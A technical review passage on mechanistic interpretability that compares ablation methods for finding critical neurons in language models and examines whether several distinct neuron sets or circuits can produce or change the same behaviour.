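Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, warned about this earlier, based on attention heads and the connections between components. One example is a tiny transformer whose weights come from a short program instead of training, so the correct mechanism is known. At each position, it outputs the share of the characters so far that are "x".

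One connection in this model supplies only the position of each token. The fifth token is in fifth place in every input, so resampling preserves this information and the connection seems unnecessary, whereas zeroing the connection destroys the information and makes it seem essential. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the correct mechanism but tested three search methods that use or approximate resampling, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and used resampling to define the correct mechanism as well. All three methods then recovered it perfectly.

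Miller and colleagues also re-examined the heads that supply the right name when GPT-2 small does the Mary and John task described earlier. The original researchers had kept those heads, replaced the others with averages, and recovered 87% of the margin between the right and wrong names. Miller and colleagues changed the replacement value, the token positions, and whether they replaced whole outputs or single connections. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. When they replaced whole outputs, resampling gave significantly lower scores than averaging. The score also rose as they used more examples to compute the average.

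Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task being studied. They recommend zero ablation for studying a task that includes the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation for studying only how the model picks the right name. But zero ablation also disturbs later layers. Averaging over a much wider range of text could address the broader question with less disturbance, since some of that text would call for a name and some wouldn't.

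### Comparisons that found little difference

Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on recurring neurons with mean ablation, replacing each neuron's activation with its average at the same token position across altered prompts with different correct answers. In each of five models, they ablated the neurons for each of six tasks and measured accuracy on all six, which gave 180 combinations.

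The accuracy lost under mean ablation correlated with the accuracy lost under zero ablation at 0.86 for neurons found with integrated gradients and 0.80 for neurons found with relevance propagation. The correlations were 0.91 to 0.98 for smaller sets, which kept only neurons that appeared on at least 75% or 85% of the examples' lists. The damage from removing a task's own neurons, relative to removing random neurons, was about the same under both kinds of ablation.

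The sizes of the effects differed between zero and mean ablation. In the two Llama models, removing neurons found with relevance propagation caused extra damage equal to 48% and 49% of the original accuracy under zero ablation, but 39% and 36% under mean ablation. Mean ablation made the neurons look more specific to their task. Removing a task's own neurons, found with integrated gradients, lowered accuracy more than removing another task's neurons, by 36.1 points under mean ablation and 29.4 points under zero ablation. One possible reason is that zeroing also removes constant signals that several tasks need.

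Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*). For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of feed-forward neurons and tested how the model performed on the other tasks without them. In their main experiments, they replaced the neurons' activations with values from a nearly identical prompt that had the opposite answer (counterfactual ablation). They compared this with mean and zero ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the accuracy lost, in points, on other tasks in the same domain, with the loss on tasks in other domains in brackets.

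| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

All three methods support the main finding that neurons important for one task matter more to tasks in the same domain than to tasks in other domains. But the size of the effect varies greatly. For physical reasoning, the loss is eight times as large with counterfactual values as with averages. The order of the domains also changes. The largest loss is in language under zero ablation and in formal reasoning under the other two methods.

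Han and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to do the most damage because it pushes the model towards the wrong answer instead of only removing information. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the margin on the original prompt and subtracts 1 on the alternative. Its average contribution is 0, so mean ablation lowers the margin by 1, while counterfactual ablation lowers it by 2. The drop in accuracy can be much more than twice as large, because an answer changes only when its margin crosses zero.

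These two studies are weaker evidence of general agreement than they seem, because both selected neurons by multiplying a gradient, or a similar signal, by the difference between the neuron's activations on two prompts. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however large that activation is, so the procedure tends to miss neurons like the 12 that Yavuz found by zeroing. Both studies also compare the effects of removing fixed groups, without re-ranking individual neurons under each kind of ablation. The results show that a broad conclusion about a group of neurons can hold across kinds of ablation, but not that each neuron would keep its rank.

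The choice of replacement seems to matter less when a score compares two measurements of the same component, as Gong and colleagues' score for backup heads does.

### Many neurons have averages close to zero

Zero and mean ablation are almost certain to agree when the average activations are close to zero, because both methods then replace an activation with nearly the same number. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) compares the two methods on the 1% of units most associated with various grammatical rules. In five families of models, where the average activations were around 0.0001 or smaller, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from zero.

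Even the high correlations may not apply to every unit. The paper describes the replacement as an average over all units in all layers. If this means every unit received the same value, large positive and negative averages could have cancelled out, and the test would provide little evidence about units with a large constant activation.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, examined the distributions of neuron activations. Their neurons are the individual numbers that attention heads produce before the final weight matrix. Most had activations spread symmetrically around zero, but a minority did not, including one in the language model RoBERTa with two peaks, neither at zero. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore also tried *peak ablation*, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. The table shows accuracy after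 they replaced a random half of these neurons in two language models and an image model, ViT.

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *None* | 55.1% | 60.1% | 80.3% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Values from random inputs | 26.0% to 29.9% | 17.9% to 27.0% | 39.3% |

The three constants gave similar results, while resampling did far more damage. This is partly because resampling changes each activation more than averaging does, as the formulas above show. The resampled values also came from unusual inputs, such as random characters or random pixels, so the values themselves may have been unusual. Yavuz's resampling had a much milder effect because the values came from very similar prompts. A "resample ablation" result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the replacement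 values came from.

Pochinkov and colleagues chose the neurons at random, so their results describe typical neurons. Neurons with large average activations are likely to be much more common at the top of a ranking based on zero ablation than in a random sample, because a large average raises the score.

### Is a steadier result more reliable?

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) uses zero ablation because its results were more consistent. Reward models are language models that score responses, and developers use them to train other models. Tanwar and Atanasova trained separate reward models to prefer helpful responses, harmless responses, or both, then removed the 10% of neurons with the highest average activations. Zero and mean ablation are likely to differ most for these neurons.

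The comparison covered 18 combinations of model and training goal, with three training runs of each. In 17 of the 18, results varied more between runs under mean ablation than under zero ablation. Average accuracy at picking the preferred response ranged from 6.7% to 79.4% under mean ablation and from 48.4% to 68.0% under zero ablation.

Consistency is a weak reason to prefer zero ablation here. Nine of the 18 results under zero ablation were within three points of 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and damage that reduces a model to guessing will give steady results regardless of what the neurons do. Mean ablation also has a problem, because an accuracy of 6.7% is far worse than guessing and missing information alone can't explain it.

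The zero-ablation results also don't show what information the neurons carry. Tanwar and Atanasova report that removing neurons associated with harmlessness slightly improved accuracy on helpfulness tests, and they conclude that such neurons often suppress the opposite goal. But on all 12 two-option helpfulness tests, in both the helpful and the harmless models, average scores above 50% fell and those below 50% rose. A model that had become worse at telling responses apart would produce the same pattern. Replacing the activations with values from other responses to similar prompts would better test whether the neurons carry information about helpfulness or harmlessness.

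### When the choice matters

The replacement matters most for neurons whose average activation is large compared with its variation. How often a neuron is active can be a useful guide. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an activation of 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest. The formulas above then give

zero-ablation effect / mean-ablation effect = 1 / (1 − p)

where each effect is the average squared change. For a specialized neuron that is active on 5% of inputs, the ratio is 1.05, so the two methods nearly agree. For a neuron that is active on 95% of inputs, it is 20. General-purpose neurons that are almost always active can therefore rank much higher under zero ablation.

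The units whose removal made language models collapse in Qin and colleagues' experiments may be an extreme case, since the size of their activations seemed to matter more than the sign. If those activations also hardly vary between texts, replacing them with their averages would leave the model working. The collapse of Inception-v3 needs a different explanation, because Ghorbani and Zou replaced the filters' outputs with averages, not zeros.

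When pruning deletes a neuron without compensating for it, zero ablation is the right test. If an engineer also adds the neuron's average contribution to the next layer as a constant, the deletion is equivalent to mean ablation. A neuron whose activation never changes is then redundant, even if the network can't work without the signal it supplies.

For a question about content, the best replacement is the neuron's activation on a prompt with the same format but a different answer. This replacement would also distinguish g from c in the earlier example.

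## Is there only one set of critical neurons?

A network often has more than one set of critical neurons. In three small language models, separate groups of neurons could each change the same answer. In GPT-2 and in a simulated nervous system, different small circuits can preserve the same behaviour, although some of them share parts that produce most of it. The number of alternatives depends on how close the network was to giving another answer and on how much error researchers accept.

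### The best pair can leave out the best neuron

A ranking of neurons gives one set of each size: the first neuron, the first two, and so on. Antverg and Belinkov call a ranking optimal if each of these sets carries more information about a property than any other set of the same size. Such a ranking may not exist, because each set has to contain the one before it, and the most informative sets may not.

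The same problem arises with ablation. In the three-neuron example, where the output is min(1, a + b) + 0.3c, the most damaging single neuron to remove is c, which lowers the output by 0.3. The most damaging pair is a and b, which lowers it by 1.0, while removing c with either of them lowers it by only 0.3. A ranking that starts with c can't have a and b as its top two, so no single ranking gives the most damaging set of every size.

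That happens because a and b can replace each other, but it can also happen when measurements are independent within each class. Toussaint (1971), in *Note on optimal selection of independent binary-valued features for pattern recognition*, showed by counterexample that the best subset need not contain the best single measurement. Cover then found a case with two measurements in which two copies of the worse one beat every other pair.

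Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs, which are equally common. One kind of neuron is right for 80% of cats and 80% of dogs. Another kind is never active for cats and is active for 55% of dogs. Within each class, the neurons respond independently. Used alone, the first kind gives an error rate of 20% and the second 22.5%. Two neurons of the first kind still give 20%, because the classifier can only guess when they disagree. One neuron of each kind gives 14.5%. Two of the second kind give 10.1%, because the image must show a dog if either is active.

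Cover and Van Campenhout (1977), in *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, proved that subsets of measurements can rank in any order of quality, provided that adding a measurement never increases the error. They concluded that no known stepwise selection method is guaranteed to find the best subset unless it tries them all.

A model with 250,880 neurons has about 10⁵⁶ sets of 12, so trying them all is impossible. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that finding a small set that reproduces the output is NP-hard for fully connected networks, even for a single input, and so is finding a small set whose removal changes the output. Guaranteeing a set close to the smallest possible size is also hard, and keeping the network shallow doesn't help. These are worst-case results, so a particular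 trained network could be easier to search, though Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

### Minimal sets and disjoint alternatives

A set of neurons is *minimal* if it has the desired effect and no smaller set within it does. A minimal set may not be the *smallest* set, because another set could have fewer neurons. Two minimal sets are *disjoint alternatives* if they have no neuron in common.

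Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the difference with a toy circuit. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

- v₁ equals x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ are both 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match.
- v₆ is always 0.

The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1, which makes it equal to x₂. Component v₁ alone gives the right output, so it is the smallest sufficient set. Components v₂ and v₄ also give the right output together, but neither does alone, so they form another minimal sufficient set, which is larger and shares no components with the first.

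Checking minimality by removing one component at a time can miss a smaller circuit that works. For example, removing any one component from the set v₁, v₂ and v₃ breaks the circuit, but v₁ works on its own. Yavuz's first check had this weakness and was later replaced with one that tests every smaller subset. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a forum post by Niels and Iván, describes a similar problem with the tests that researchers used for the Mary and John task. A circuit can pass those tests for being faithful, complete and minimal while containing a smaller circuit that also passes them.

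If adding neurons to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, a neuron is critical by itself only if it belongs to every sufficient set. So if two sufficient sets have no neurons in common, no single neuron is critical. Destroying the behaviour requires removing at least one neuron from every sufficient set. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest set of neurons whose removal does this is also the smallest necessary set. In the three-neuron example, a and b can each supply the capped term alone, so the necessary set for that term is the pair.

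### From Scar to Simba

Yavuz looked for alternative sets of critical neurons in pretrained language models, starting from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Removing 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without those neurons and 0.91 without 18 random neurons from the same layers. Goodfire's public write-up doesn't report whether removing fewer neurons, or different ones, would have had the same effect.

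Yavuz wrote 20 questions that each take two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters got nearly all the separate facts right but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. For each model, Yavuz studied the 10 or 11 questions that it answered correctly and where the correct answer's logit was at least 1 higher than that of the intermediate answer, such as Simba.

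While a model answered the full question, Yavuz replaced neurons' activations at the last token with their values from a run on the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In this example, the margin was the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba", and the answer counted as flipped if the margin fell below zero. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons by measured effect and gradient estimate, as in the study of capital cities, and tested all 4,096 subsets.

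| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Smallest flipping set, range | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Smallest flipping set, median | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped answers with disjoint alternatives | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Changing 12 random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer. For eight of the 28 flipped answers, changing one neuron was enough. Flipping the answer to the *Lion King* question took at least four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Any two sets of seven or more neurons chosen from 12 must overlap, so this test could not have found two separate sets for that question in Llama or Gemma.

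Yavuz searched only the 12 selected neurons, so at least 17 of the 28 flipped answers have disjoint alternatives under this definition. The whole network may contain disjoint alternatives for the others too, and smaller flipping sets may exist outside the 12. The selection also favours neurons that have an effect individually, so it could miss those that matter only in combination.

Yavuz identified the disjoint sets from the margin and didn't check what the models wrote when only those sets were changed. For the *Lion King* question, Yavuz did check four sets of four neurons in Qwen. Each set made the model write "Simba", but all four sets contained the same two neurons.

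Some of the effect was general disruption, so the neurons did more than supply the name "Simba". Activations from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92% of its original size, depending on the model, compared with 152% to 189% for activations from the matching first step.

### Why uncertain answers have more alternatives

The neurons' effects were nearly additive, though a subset's combined effect was typically about a fifth smaller than the sum of its members' separate effects. A model that multiplies this sum by a constant of about 0.8 explained 84% to 90% of the variation in the subsets' effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs clearly departed from simple addition, but rounding errors of up to half a logit could have hidden smaller interactions.

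Disjoint alternatives existed for 13 of the 15 flipped answers with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz treats this link between confidence and disjoint alternatives as exploratory because the cutoff was chosen after seeing the results for Qwen. The questions also differed in ways other than their margins.

Such a link could arise simply because the neurons' contributions add up. Suppose four neurons each lower the margin by 2. If the margin is 3, any two flip the answer, so the first two and the last two are disjoint alternatives. If the margin is 5, flipping the answer takes three neurons, and any two sets of three share at least two members. The neurons contribute the same amounts in both cases, but only the less confident answer has disjoint alternatives.

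These are alternative ways to *change* an answer, so they don't show that the model has a spare mechanism for producing it. If changing either of two sets flips the answer, the original answer depends on both staying unchanged. In the "an" group, by contrast, some pairs of neurons can preserve the prediction without the other four.

The selected neurons were also specific to their questions. When Yavuz reworded a question, the subsets ranked almost the same by effect, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. But using the same 12 neurons on a different two-step question, with activations from that question's own first step, lowered the margin by only 9% to 18%. Even if one question had a unique critical set, that set would probably not be the critical set for two-step questions in general.

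### Different circuits for the same task

Whether several circuits can *preserve* the same behaviour is a separate question. Yavuz reports that Méloux and colleagues tested in 2025 whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that a network's behaviour determines a single explanation. They used networks small enough to list every candidate. On toy tasks, explanations generally weren't identifiable, because several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and one circuit could have several interpretations.

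The second problem can remain even if everyone agrees on which neurons are critical. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B, and is 0 when both are 0 and 1 when both are 1. If A and B never differ in the tests, the neuron could be computing "A and B", computing "A or B", or copying either input.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so the results don't transfer directly to neurons. They trained a search to keep few connections while preserving performance on the task, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

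On the Mary and John task, the first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. They shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. On eight other benchmark tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%.

Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 connections. The real ones shared twice as many despite the penalty, although Chen and colleagues describe such overlaps as close to chance. Removing the first circuit lowered accuracy to 46%, even though more than 90% of the second remained. The second circuit may need some of the shared connections, or it may work alone but fail alongside the rest of the model. The latter is plausible because the search favoured circuits whose removal breaks the task.

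### Do the alternatives share a core?

If all the alternatives contain the same essential parts, one could call those parts critical and ignore the differences. Chen and colleagues tested this idea by finding 20 circuits for the Mary and John task. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20.

They take this low overlap as evidence against a common mechanism, but the 11 connections found in all 20 circuits matter despite being so few. If the searches had chosen connections at random, the chance of even one appearing in every circuit would be practically zero. Keeping only those 11 also gave over 90% accuracy. Circuits can therefore overlap very little and still share a small core that accounts for most of their accuracy.

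Among the 11 connections, Chen and colleagues found three that gave 86.7% accuracy on their own. These link the input to the first feed-forward block, that block to an attention head near the end, and that head to the output. Removing any one of the three from the otherwise intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or more. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

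Any two of the three connections in this core are critical together, though none is critical alone. This is odd because the three form a chain, so removing one connection already breaks it. Removing a second should do further damage only if the connections also serve other routes through the model.

Narrowing the task can also remove the need for the core. With all three connections excluded, the search couldn't find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task, which is evidence that the full task has a core. But when Chen and colleagues separated the sentences by the order of the names, the search found small, accurate circuits without them.

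Alternative circuits also differ less when success is defined more strictly. Chen and colleagues ran another search method from different starting values. When the circuits only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair had a Jaccard index of 0.064. When they had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens, the lowest index was 0.340.

### The answer changes with the error allowed

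*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect of the success criterion in a simulation of part of a fly's nervous system. It has 4,604 neurons and uses measured wiring, so it isn't a trained network, but the question about sufficient sets is the same. Stimulating one neuron produces a walking rhythm in the motor neurons.

Earlier researchers had reduced the simulation to 148 neurons: the stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons and three others, numbered 277, 617 and 1167. Mahdavi and colleagues kept the stimulated neuron and the motor neurons, and tested different choices of the others. They measured the average fall in a rhythm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 32 random settings of the simulation.

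| Other neurons kept | Average fall in score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.912 |
| Any two of 277, 617 and 1167 | 0.912 |
| 277, 617 and 1167 | 0.017 |
| 277, 617 and 86 | 0.078 |
| 277, 617, 1167 and 86 | 0.0004 |

If the average fall may be at most 0.05, the published circuit is the only set of 148 neurons found to be sufficient. If the limit is 0.10, at least three sets of 148 or 149 neurons are sufficient. One of them replaces neuron 1167, which seems indispensable at the 0.05 limit, with neuron 86.

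Neuron 86 is neither necessary nor inert. The simulated fly can walk without it, but it can partly replace 1167, and adding it to the published circuit nearly eliminates the remaining damage. A test that records only success or failure would miss that improvement.

An average can also hide large drops in individual settings. In the worst of the 32 settings, the published circuit's score fell by 0.332. With neuron 86 added, the score never fell by more than 0.004, and this was the only set tested that lost less than 0.05 in every setting. By that stricter standard, neuron 86 would look necessary too.

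The set at 0.05 is unique only among those Mahdavi and colleagues tried, and there are about 15 billion ways to choose three neurons. Their search also doesn't always find the smallest set. In an experiment that compared two definitions of walking, it kept 155 neurons for the original definition, even though the 148-neuron circuit satisfies it. The sets for the two definitions shared only 3 of 11 neurons beyond the fixed 145, but part of that difference may come from the imperfect search.

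### When alternatives are harmless

An engineer pruning a network can keep any one of several sets of neurons if they all do the same job, but sets that look equivalent in a test may behave differently on other inputs. Hadad and colleagues searched small image networks for sets of neurons or filters that kept the output close to the original on sampled images. They then checked whether each set would keep the output close for every slight change to those images. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the sets did.

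When they built this requirement into the search and proved that each set met it, the sets were only slightly larger. For digits, the average size rose from 12.6 to 15.8 neurons. The proofs took about ten minutes per set, compared with a third of a second for the ordinary search. Current methods can't handle large language models.

A shared core is also less informative about a particular behaviour if its neurons do something that almost every task needs. Every alternative circuit might need such neurons, and removing them would stop many other behaviours as well as the one being studied.

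Alternative sets of neurons matter most to someone who wants to switch off a behaviour. Deleting one set that is sufficient for the behaviour may leave another that still produces it, and the smallest deletion that stops the behaviour on the test questions may not be enough when the model is more confident. Yavuz therefore recommends that researchers who report a group of neurons also report the model's original margin and the sizes of the subsets that have the same effect.
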